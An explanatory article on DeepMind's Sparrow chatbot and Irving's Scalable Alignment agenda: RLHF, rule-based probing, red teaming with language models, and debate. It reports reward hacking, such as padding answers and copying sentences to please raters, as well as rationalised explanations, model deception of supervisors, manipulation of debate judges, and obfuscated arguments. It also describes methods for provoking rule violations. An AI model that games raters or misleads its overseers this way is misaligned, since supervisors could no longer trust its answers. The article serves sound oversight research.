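# Sparrow and Geoffrey Irving's Scalable Alignment agenda at DeepMind

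## The Scalable Alignment team and the problem it set out to solve

Sparrow was an experimental chatbot, built on a large language model, that the London AI company DeepMind described in September 2022. It answered factual questions and used Google Search to find supporting evidence, and DeepMind trained it to follow a written list of rules. Amelia (Mia) Glaese and Nat McAleese were the technical leads. Geoffrey Irving, who led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, was one of the project's three supervisors. DeepMind did not release Sparrow at the time because, as Irving said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". His team's agenda, which helps explain the project, was to help people judge AI systems whose work is hard to judge.

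### Training on judgements that can be wrong

Language models first learn to predict text, mostly from the internet. This makes them fluent and gives them a good deal of knowledge, but a model that predicts text well may still answer questions badly, and nobody can write a program that measures how good an answer is. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of outputs that paid raters judge to be better. Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers use the raters' judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score an output. They then train the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

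Suppose a user asks why a particular bridge collapsed, and a rater has to choose between a halting answer that correctly blames a design fault and a fluent, well-organised one that wrongly blames corrosion. The rater is not an engineer and has only a few minutes, so she picks the fluent answer in good faith. Nothing in the data marks the corrosion claim as false. Even if every later step works as its designers intended, the reward model learns from her choice and thousands like it to score confident, tidy explanations highly, and the language model shifts towards writing them whether or not they are true.

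The same gap is there in the mathematics. In an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the best of four texts, y₀ to y₃, written in response to an input x. The reward model r gives each text a number. The probability it assigns to the rater picking text b is

P(b) = exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ)

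and training adjusts r to make this probability high for the texts that raters really picked. The language model π then learns to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where ρ is the model before this stage of training and β sets the price of drifting away from it. The penalty keeps the text coherent and holds π near the range in which r is a reliable guide to the raters' choices. It offers little protection against the corrosion answer. A well-written falsehood can be quite probable under ρ too, and r scores it highly because the raters did.

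Ziegler and colleagues may have run into a mild form of the problem. They trained a summariser on 60,000 human judgements, and it became what they called a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the article and skipping the preamble. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries. The researchers offered two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and their instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Some raters may also have looked for copied sentences to check accuracy quickly, in which case the model had learned to pass that check. The researchers added that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who trained it, since a model that exploits their quirks will do well.

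Irving described a plainer case in Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024). In the first RLHF work he took part in at OpenAI, the researchers capped the number of words in an output. Raters liked long answers, so the model used all the words allowed and then chose longer words. Much of the apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for this.

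An attentive reader can spot padding and copying, but attention is not enough to judge a long technical argument or an answer that rests on hundreds of documents. Expert raters help somewhat, though Irving pointed out that experts share many of the usual human biases and tend to know only a narrow area. Scalable oversight means methods that let people correctly supervise models on tasks those people could not judge well unaided.

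### Irving's route from OpenAI to DeepMind

Irving came to language models through this problem. Before leading OpenAI's Reflection Team, he co-led a Google Brain project on neural networks that prove theorems, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when he arrived at OpenAI in 2017, his colleague Paul Christiano was already sketching safety schemes in which language models would break hard questions into smaller pieces of reasoning. Christiano and Alec Radford tried RLHF on language that summer, but it did not work.

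Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei developed their safety schemes as thought experiments and small mathematical models. In July 2022, in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving explained that the schemes required people and machines to talk problems through in language, so testing them required real language models and real people. This effort led to the 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues, which Amodei, Christiano and Irving co-authored. With only 5,000 human comparisons, they changed the style of a language model's text so that people preferred it to the original model's text 86% of the time. Style was a convenient place to start, but the larger reason they gave for working on language was that an agent may need to communicate back to a person to get more accurate supervision.

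Irving continued this work at DeepMind and argued for staying with language. He told AXRP that a developer will need language to align any task X, so the research problem is always "language plus X". Choosing language as X leaves fewer things to study at once.

Irving changed his mind about using summarisation as a test. He had thought a rater would need only the article and the summary, but a good summary may explain jargon or convert a currency using facts that are not in the article. That was one reason to move to questions on any subject, with evidence from outside sources. This led to GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supported its answers with quotations, and then to Sparrow.

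### The plan of May 2022

Four months before Sparrow appeared, DeepMind had two teams working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Shah and Irving (2022) wrote in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* that, very roughly, the Alignment team would generate approaches and the Scalable Alignment team would make them scale. The Alignment team, which included Rohin Shah, studied how an AI system might knowingly act against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects and used conceptual arguments to check whether a technique could plausibly scale, which was fast but gave less feedback from reality. Irving's Scalable Alignment team ran fewer projects and tried the most promising approaches on the strongest models available. Its stated goal was to make highly capable agents do what people want "even when it is difficult for humans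 to know what that is".

That goal meant studying people as well as machine learning. DeepMind's job advert *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment* described assisting human judgement with evidence, arguments and pointers to subtleties, and noted that the uncertainties were "about humans, not just ML". The team was recruiting machine learning researchers and also cognitive scientists, who did not need machine learning experience.

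Shah and Irving started from the default approach of pretraining a model and then training it on human judgements. They saw several ways this could go wrong. The judgements could be flawed, as with the bridge. The agent's reasoning could stay hidden, so nobody would know why it gave a good answer or whether it would give another. And an agent that reasoned well in training could still fail in a different situation. Irving later gave 80,000 Hours an example of this last problem from Sparrow. One version was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems while still avoiding such statements in its factual answers.

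The plan had a remedy for each problem. Agents would help people supervise them by explaining themselves, citing evidence and arguing against themselves when wrong, and raters would also get advice from peers, experts and the wider public. Researchers would try to expose hidden reasoning by making an agent's explanations match the process that produced its answers. They would also search for failures that do not show up in normal use, a practice known as red teaming, which can use language models as the attackers.

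Shah and Irving argued that none of this is sufficient in pieces:

- If the rater gets help but the explanations do not match the real reasoning, she may be reading rationalisations. The agent arrives at "corrosion" in one way and justifies it in another, and she checks the justification.
- If the explanations match but the rater gets no help, the method does not scale. A full record of an agent's reasoning might run to terabytes even after compression, and no one can read that.
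- With both in place, people will still miss rare failures unless they search for them.
- The search depends on the other two parts, because without them the searchers have no good definition of a failure.

This is a convincing case that each part is necessary. The three may not be enough, though, and Shah and Irving presented them as only part of a plan. The requirement that explanations match the real reasoning also proved hard to state. By 2024 Irving thought the obvious version was wrong. He told Clearer Thinking that mathematicians often guess a result and then write a proof to check it, so the proof did not produce the guess. He expected capable machines to work the same way, and was still unsure what to require instead.

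The post's example of help for supervisors was debate, in which two models argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. Shah and Irving did not expect the final system to look much like that, and they interpreted the idea more loosely as "agents should critique themselves". A critique here is a written account of the flaws in an answer. In the bridge case, a model as capable as the one that blamed corrosion would point the rater to the inspection records that contradict it. This would also help with the terabytes of data, since the rater would not have to search through all of it. Shah and Irving pictured all the possible debates about a question as an enormous tree. The judge follows a single path through it, and training aims to make that path reflect the whole tree. Irving told AXRP that he was fairly confident models would end up critiquing themselves, but much less confident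 about the details of the surrounding scheme.

This approach rests on the assumption that models can be brought to try, roughly, to explain themselves. Many safety researchers worry that a model will instead deceive its supervisors. Irving said he mostly worked on a different part of the problem, which was how to make the process of explanation powerful and forgiving of human mistakes if the assumption holds. He thought a full solution would need to address both parts.

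### The capabilities objection

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether this programme might make things worse if the danger comes from stronger AI. A method that gets good behaviour out of weak human signals also gets more useful behaviour out of them, so research on scalable oversight looks a lot like research on making AI more capable.

Irving mostly agreed that the worry was relevant. He said any defence had to be about differential progress, meaning that the work must improve people's control over AI systems more than it speeds up the development of stronger ones. He defended his own work as necessary, because he did not see how getting models to report honestly could solve the problem alone. Honest models, he argued, could tell people basic things about what they were doing, but could not convey complicated reasons, such as a conclusion drawn from 100 terabytes of data. He therefore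 felt "sort of forced into this kind of work", even though it also makes models more capable. He conceded that it risked accelerating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

Irving's reply is candid, but it only partly answers the objection. He explained why somebody has to do this research eventually, but he did not show that the net effect is good when the company doing it is also building stronger models, and he gave no estimate of that effect.

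His later views arguably strengthen the objection. In 2026, by then chief scientist of a new alignment organisation called Resolution, he told 80,000 Hours that trial and error with scalable oversight favours capabilities. A lab notices and fixes mistakes that make a model weak, he said, but a model with an alignment mistake may be strong and look fine until it does something irreversible. He still thought scalable oversight was one of the likelier parts of a solution, but wanted much more theory to guide the choice of method.

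### What ties Sparrow to the team

The May 2022 post lists GopherCite and a paper on red teaming with language models among the team's work, but it does not mention Sparrow, which was not yet public. Later documents connect Sparrow to the team. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the company's announcement of Sparrow, ends by inviting applications to "our Scalable Alignment team". A talk notice, Bayes Centre's *Building Safer Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (2023), places the Sparrow co-author Rory Greig on the Scalable Alignment team and describes Sparrow as his team's work. The most direct evidence is *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, a March 2023 outline that lists Sparrow first under the heading "Scalable alignment (led by Geoffrey Irving)".

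The Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), lists Irving as corresponding author and as a supervisor, together with Lisa Anne Hendricks and McAleese. It gives DeepMind as the affiliation of all 34 authors, without listing their teams. They include project managers, people who worked on ethics and the wording of the rules, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as a research adviser. Irving's team collaborated widely within the company, so authorship of the paper does not show that someone was on the team.

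In the Sparrow paper, Glaese and colleagues also shared the team's diagnosis, writing that human supervision works "only if the humans are well-informed and motivated" and if data collection can withstand human error. They chose dialogue as Sparrow's task partly to build experience and infrastructure for later using conversation between people and models to help judge whether a model had behaved well. They acknowledged that Sparrow was far from that goal, since their methods dealt only with harms in individual answers that raters could detect "without significant help".

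## How Sparrow helped people judge its answers

The rater in the bridge example had to give a single verdict on everything, and she had nothing to check the corrosion claim against. Sparrow's designers tried to fix the first problem by asking raters for targeted judgements, which are answers to narrow questions such as whether the chatbot had broken one stated rule. For the second, they gave raters inline evidence, a passage from the web shown beside an answer. Most of the rest of the method was ordinary RLHF.

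### The training loop

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Glaese and colleagues prompted it with a hand-written sample conversation in which a polite, well-informed assistant answers a user's questions. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so this prompt was enough to produce a working chatbot. That chatbot was the starting point for training and the main baseline.

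Paid raters then did two tasks. In the preference task, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next turns. There were usually four, two with evidence and two without, so each choice also showed whether evidence was worth including. In adversarial probing, a rater received one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tried to steer the chatbot into breaking it. The same rater then marked on a five-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule.

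The researchers trained separate reward models for preferences and rules. The preference model, which has the same mathematical form as the one Ziegler and colleagues used, learned from about 73,000 comparisons, nearly a third of them reused from GopherCite. The rule model learned mainly from 14,576 probing conversations. It takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot followed that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, a single model can handle all 23 rules.

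In reinforcement learning, Sparrow generated one turn at a time. Its reward was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for badly formatted text. Sparrow also generated the user's turns, so it could produce whole conversations by itself. The researchers then gave the improved model to raters, added the raters' new judgements to the data and repeated the process. This let people look for failures in the current model, which may differ from the previous model's failures.

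According to the paper's list of contributions, Glaese, McAleese and Maja Trebacz designed and built the model architecture. Glaese and McAleese built the rule reward model with John Aslanides. Trebacz and McAleese built the preference reward model with Aslanides and Vlad Firoiu, and are listed first among the people who designed and ran the data collection. McAleese and Glaese are listed first for the reinforcement learning scheme, and Trebacz is listed first for the search system. Aslanides did much of the supporting engineering, including the software that served the models and the interface that raters used. Irving supervised, and also worked on search, data collection and evaluation.

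### One rule at a time

Preferences alone were a poor guide to harm. People liked the answers from a version trained only on preference scores much more than the baseline's, but that version also broke more rules when people probed it.

The team based its rules about harm on published research on harmful language, and consulted an in-house legal expert on medical, legal and financial advice. Other rules required Sparrow to stay on topic or barred it from claiming a body or feelings. Each rule had to be short and make sense by itself, since a rater might see it without the others.

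To test whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the baseline chatbot. In 538 of them, raters tried to make it break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged the conversations again, two for each rule.

Raters who aimed at a specific rule were better at getting the chatbot to break it. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people seldom thought to try even though it was on the list. The raters who judged the conversations afterwards also agreed more about specific rules. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

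α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Raters agreed more about whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules (an alpha of 0.53) than about whether it broke the general rule (0.37). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so raters disagreed 47% as often as chance would predict with the specific rules and 63% as often with the general one. This is a real improvement, but 0.53 is still modest, and raters can all agree and still be wrong.

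Specific rules also seemed to make better training data. The researchers used the same 538 conversations, with 30% held back for testing, to train two classifiers. One took the rule as input, and the other only labelled conversations safe or unsafe. They compared the two by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier rates a random conversation that broke a rule as riskier than a random one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier that saw the rule scored 0.85, and the general one scored 0.77. With half the training data, the scores fell to 0.81 and 0.69 respectively.

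This comparison is harder to interpret than the one between raters. The rule classifier answered a yes-or-no question in words, so it could use what the language model had already learned from text, while the general classifier used a new output layer trained from scratch. Some of the gap may be due to that difference rather than to the rules.

Narrow rules miss problems that nobody wrote a rule for. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health, made this objection in VentureBeat and said he would prefer systems that learn and adjust their own rules. The researchers' data partly support him. Among 566 conversations in which raters probed the general rule, at least 19 contained harms that no specific rule covered. Glaese and colleagues' examples include advice on poisoning people and a failure to refer suicidal users to a helpline. The general rule helped the team find such gaps, which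 they could then fill with new rules. Developers can also change how much each written rule counts after they have collected the data, which may not be possible with the systems Zuccarelli prefers.

### Evidence beside the answer

Sparrow's use of evidence came from GopherCite, which DeepMind had described six months earlier. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter model to answer a question and then quote a passage supporting the answer. The system sent the question to Google Search and gave the model the resulting pages. When the model began a quotation, the software restricted it to text that appeared word for word in one of those pages, so it could not invent a quote. McAleese and Vladimir Mikulik proposed the approach, and Irving built the first version of the software that enforced exact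 quotation.

Irving told AXRP that showing a rater a bare answer to a random factual question was "stupid". The rater needs information she can trust so that she can check the answer against it. GopherCite's raters therefore judged whether each response was plausible, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

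Raters still answered both questions about Sparrow, but the evidence reached them differently. GopherCite handled single questions, while Sparrow had to handle follow-ups such as "What do they do up there?", so it wrote its own search query from the conversation so far. The software fetched a fragment of up to 500 characters from a search result, gave it to Sparrow and showed it beside the answer. GopherCite had chosen its quotation from a much longer text, but a whole conversation left Sparrow no room for a text that long.

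A side benefit of the change was that Sparrow's raters saw a passage that was available to the model when it wrote the answer. GopherCite picked its quotation after writing the answer, so the quotation could be a rationalisation. Sparrow could still ignore its passage. When asked about spinning black holes, it retrieved a page about their speed limit and then gave a muddled explanation based on an unrelated theorem.

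When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer both plausible and supported 78% of the time. The baseline's rate was 61% when it had to search every time and 70% when searching was optional. Sparrow's decisions about whether an answer needed evidence matched raters' judgments in over 90% of cases. On GopherCite's test questions, the two systems had similar rates of supported answers, and people preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, although Sparrow had a quarter as many parameters.

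A plausible answer supported by a quotation can still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted an article containing the company's slogan. With better instructions, raters might have rejected that answer, and their comments suggest they knew such claims were not literally true. The researchers also identified a deeper problem with requiring quotations. If no page says that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, the system has nothing to quote for the correct answer, so the requirement favors the wrong one.

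Sparrow made subtler mistakes of this kind. It named *A Midsummer Night's Dream* as the most performed Shakespeare play, "staged 118 times", and the passage beside the answer seemed to confirm this. But on the full web page, the 118 was a count within a sample of 1,000 productions. In another conversation, Sparrow mistook a sport's speed rating of 7.88 out of 10 for a time in seconds, and told the user that many people had swum 100 metres that fast. A rater who knows something about swimming would catch that error, but would probably miss the Shakespeare one unless she opened the page. In the bridge case, a website that blamed corrosion would make the wrong answer look well supported.

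The Sparrow team therefore checked correctness separately. Raters held 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the baseline that could not search, and some of the authors then checked the factual claims against outside sources. They judged 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, against 63% for the baseline. The figures for fully true answers were 63% and 44%. This suggests that evidence helped, but the sample was small, the authors were grading their own system, and the raters were not trying to elicit wrong answers. The authors noted that wrong answers were not difficult to find for anyone who tried.

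Raters called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of these conversations, compared with 54% for the baseline. On average, their trust rose roughly in step with accuracy. It is less clear whether a quotation made them more cautious about wrong answers.

### Hostile questions written by a model

Adversarial probing depends on people thinking of ways to make a model misbehave, which is slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to do much of this work. Glaese, McAleese, Aslanides and Irving co-wrote the paper.

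The researchers gave DeepMind's Gopher model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had half a million different questions. They put these to a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. They then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke more offensive replies. One version drew them over 40% of the time, but it relied largely on one trick, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

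The results also depend on the classifier. Irving told AXRP that false alarms are tolerable, because people can check the flagged replies and discard the harmless ones. But people never see the harmful replies that the classifier misses, so Perez and colleagues recommended using the method in addition to human testing.

For Sparrow, the team asked Chinchilla to list questions of particular kinds, such as medical, legal or sexual ones, to put to "someone" or "an AI". The team used these to open training conversations, alongside hostile conversations written by people. Adding the hostile material made Sparrow break rules less often, and it broke them least often when the team also trained on the rule scores. The team added the human-written and machine-written material together, so the experiment does not show how much the machine-written questions contributed.

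### Combining the scores

Training was not the only use for the reward models. Before each reply, the full version of Sparrow drafted eight answers, four without searching and four based on search results, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score:

R_rerank = [exp(R_pr) / (exp(R_pr) + exp(AVG(R_pr)))] × (R_rule₁ × R_rule₂ × … × R_ruleₙ)^(1/n)

R_pr is the answer's preference score and AVG(R_pr) is the average preference score, so the first factor is 0.5 for an average answer and approaches 1 for one that scores far above average. Each R_rule is the estimated probability that the answer follows a particular rule. The nth root of the product of these n probabilities is their geometric mean.

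An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Answer A is popular, with a preference score of 1, but it almost certainly breaks one rule, on which it scores 0.1. It scores 0.9 on every other rule. Answer B has a preference score of 0, which is average, but it breaks no rules and scores 0.9 on all of them.

| | Preference factor | Rule factor, 3 rules | Total, 3 rules | Rule factor, 23 rules | Total, 23 rules |
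|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Answer B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

B wins with three rules, but A wins once there are six and wins comfortably with 23, although it is just as likely as before to break the same rule. The geometric mean spreads one bad score across all the rules, so any single violation counts less as rules are added. If the formula multiplied the rule scores without taking the root, B would win however many rules there were.

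The example shows that the formula permits such a choice, but not how often Sparrow made one, and the team's best results came from a system that used the formula. But Irving told VentureBeat that the long-term goal was to have many more rules. Dilution would get worse as the list grew. A developer could avoid it by rejecting any answer that falls below a minimum score on a serious rule.

### What still got through

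When people tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. DeepMind reported that the baseline broke the rules about three times as often. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the general harm rule and the four about being helpful.

The average covers large differences between rules. Training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested several reasons. They had collected less data on some rules to protect raters from distressing material. Many of the people who compared answers had never worked on the rules, so they may have preferred rule-breaking answers without realising it. Sparrow also often found convincing search results to support bad answers.

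In one conversation, a user described a red, watering eye that was sensitive to light and asked whether it could be an infection. Sparrow replied that, according to the internet, it could be, and advised seeing a doctor. The rater marked this as probably breaking the rule on medical advice. In another, a user kept insisting that women cannot park, and Sparrow cited an article reporting that researchers had found men were better at parking. The team's two aids conflicted here, because a source makes an answer easier to check but also makes raters and users more likely to accept an answer that Sparrow should not have given.

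Reinforcement learning also made one kind of bias worse. BBQ is a test that describes people from different social groups and asks questions about them. In its ambiguous questions, the description does not contain the answer, so the correct reply is "I don't know". The bias score is

s_ambig = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × M_SR / (M_SR + M_SC) − 1]

where M_SR counts the replies that fit a stereotype and M_SC those that go against it. A score of 0 means no bias overall. After reinforcement learning, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and it rose in 10 of the 11 categories.

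Much of the increase came from guessing. Accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 65% because the model answered "I don't know" less often. Dividing the average bias scores by the error rates gives a tilt towards stereotypes of about 0.38 before training and 0.29 after. These rough figures suggest that the model's guesses became more frequent but not more stereotyped. The test also differed from normal use because the researchers first had to show the model five answered examples. Without them, the prompted baseline declined to answer any of the questions.

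A rater looking at one guess at a time could hardly have noticed this pattern. Glaese and colleagues said their methods could deal with readily detectable harms, which do not include this pattern or a well-sourced mistake that the rater does not know enough to catch.

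## Dialogue and debate as the next step

People can often see a mistake they overlooked once someone points it out. Glaese and colleagues therefore wanted people and models to discuss a model's behaviour before anyone judged it, an approach they called dialogue for supervision.

### The boyfriend conversation

The Sparrow paper illustrates the idea with a conversation in which a user tried to trick Sparrow into misbehaving. The user asked for help finding a boyfriend, then asked for someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it could not feel love, that they had already established that the user wanted a man, and that it was "clearly not a male".

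Several of the paper's authors discussed this reply on Slack. One thought Sparrow had assumed that the user was a woman, but then agreed with a colleague that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said. Another pointed out that Sparrow had not made clear that it has no gender itself. Glaese and colleagues concluded that the reply did not break the first rule but might break another, and that Sparrow had no need to mention gender.

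The exchange shows how a careful reader can misread a short conversation, and how settling one complaint can hide another. In the correction, the author who defended Sparrow wrote that it "explicitly says it doesn't know the gender", but the printed conversation contains no such statement, and nobody objected. The authors edited the exchange for publication, so something may have been left out.

One anecdote cannot show that discussion makes verdicts more accurate on average. Glaese and colleagues picked the example, and one person with more time might have found the same flaws alone. Discussion can also lead people to abandon a correct view. People made all the corrections in this example. Glaese and colleagues expected that capable models could make them too, but did not test this.

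The paper's conclusion describes Sparrow's progress as "width", meaning that it had many detailed rules and could draw on outside knowledge to cover more topics. It still lacked "depth", or careful handling of each topic. To add depth, the paper proposes models that reason in several steps and leave a record people can check, along with debate, dialogue for supervision, better ways of choosing rules, and research on how people respond to these methods. The Shakespeare answer illustrates the difference, because search supplied a passage but the rater needed someone to tell her what the number in it counted.

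### The debate game

Debate rewards a second model for pointing out flaws in the first model's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the model that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, but the models may agree, and neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, developers can use a model's first answer and skip the debate.

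In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, proposes Alaska, and another, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and not others, such as one about Bali's beaches. If both models always choose their strongest reply, this single line shows which answer the whole tree of possible arguments favours.

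This depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They left it to experiments to show whether the claim holds for real people and models, but they proved a result about an idealised version of the game. Replace the judge with a fast computer procedure H that returns 1 for true and 0 for false. The kinds of question it can settle depend on how much help it gets:

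- H(q): it answers the question q directly.
- ∃x H(q, x): Alice offers an answer x, and H checks it.
- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): Alice offers an answer x that H still accepts whatever objection y Bob makes.

Longer debates add more turns to the formula. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly an enormous amount of time.

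For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

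The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge answers the final small question correctly. Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". The honest debater might also have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. These versions also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

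The experiment Irving and colleagues reported in 2018 used images instead of language. Two players saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The researchers had already trained the judge, a neural network, to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

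| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change its story | Honest player wins, liar must commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Forcing the liar to name its false digit in advance made a large difference, even though the researchers gave it the win if any of the nine false digits worked. The players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge, so they came fairly close to perfect play. Neither player could fake a pixel, whereas a debater using words can make things up. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found lying "extremely difficult" in informal games but left proper experiments for later.

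### Two other forms of machine help

Glaese and colleagues cited debate together with two other proposals from 2018. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly and repeat the process with harder questions. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which developers train assistants on tasks that people can judge, then use those assistants to help people judge harder tasks.

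In the bridge case, amplification would let the rater ask separate questions about the steel, the load and the inspection records. Recursive reward modelling would give her an assistant for checking load calculations, trained with help from earlier raters. Debate would give her a model that wins by finding flaws in the corrosion explanation. Developers can combine the three, but only debate relies on competition to expose mistakes.

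### Irving's changes to the game

By 2022 Irving thought a silent judge was a mistake. He told AXRP that people need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood. He expected debaters to learn to encourage this, because a model with the better case could change its approach if it found out before the end that the judge had missed the point.

Filan worried that a model could use what it learned about the judge to manipulate her. Irving accepted some risk but thought the benefits were much greater. He would not feel safe with a strong, malicious debater that was harmless only because it understood people poorly, so he thought the game itself had to make honesty the best strategy.

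A debate also has to end in facts that the judge can check, and few facts are known to everybody. This was one reason for building GopherCite, since quotations from web pages give debaters many more places to end an argument. But Irving had not yet built the full system, with long debates over several rounds, and he said most of the uncertainty remained.

### Early results and a theoretical obstacle

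Glaese and colleagues called the early evidence mixed. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. That year, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that showing people explanations for different answers did not make them more accurate. These results are compatible, because a person can notice more flaws and still reach the wrong verdict.

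Later researchers often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. According to a survey of earlier work in *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. That is a good reason to give the consultant an opponent, but an opponent does not always help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on many tasks in 2024, with weak language models as judges. According to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger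 Models*, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI to test debate with people, had described a theoretical obstacle to debate in 2020, the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a model supports the corrosion story with 100 technical steps, one of which is false. Its opponent can detect that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the false step, and the first model may be unable to find it either. Any step the judge checks will probably be correct, so the false conclusion is easier to defend than to refute.

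In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and the prover chooses which estimate to challenge. The estimator therefore does not need to find the false step to doubt the argument. In a simplified case with 100 independent steps, if the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance.

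Their guarantee requires the conclusion to stay stable when the estimates change slightly. If the estimator gives each step 99.9% instead, the whole argument rises to 90%, and it would be hard to tell which estimate was right. The remedy therefore offers little protection when a long argument is this fragile.

### Human judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people, using questions about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. Among people who answered a question, judged a debate alone, and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

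This is encouraging, but the 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. The people who read debates happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group. By the end, the two groups were only about nine points apart.

Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that several judges might resist bias better than one. But letting people discuss a debate with each other did not help, as their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. This is weak evidence against the lesson that the Sparrow paper drew from the boyfriend conversation, because these were strangers with three to ten minutes to talk, not colleagues who had written the rules together.

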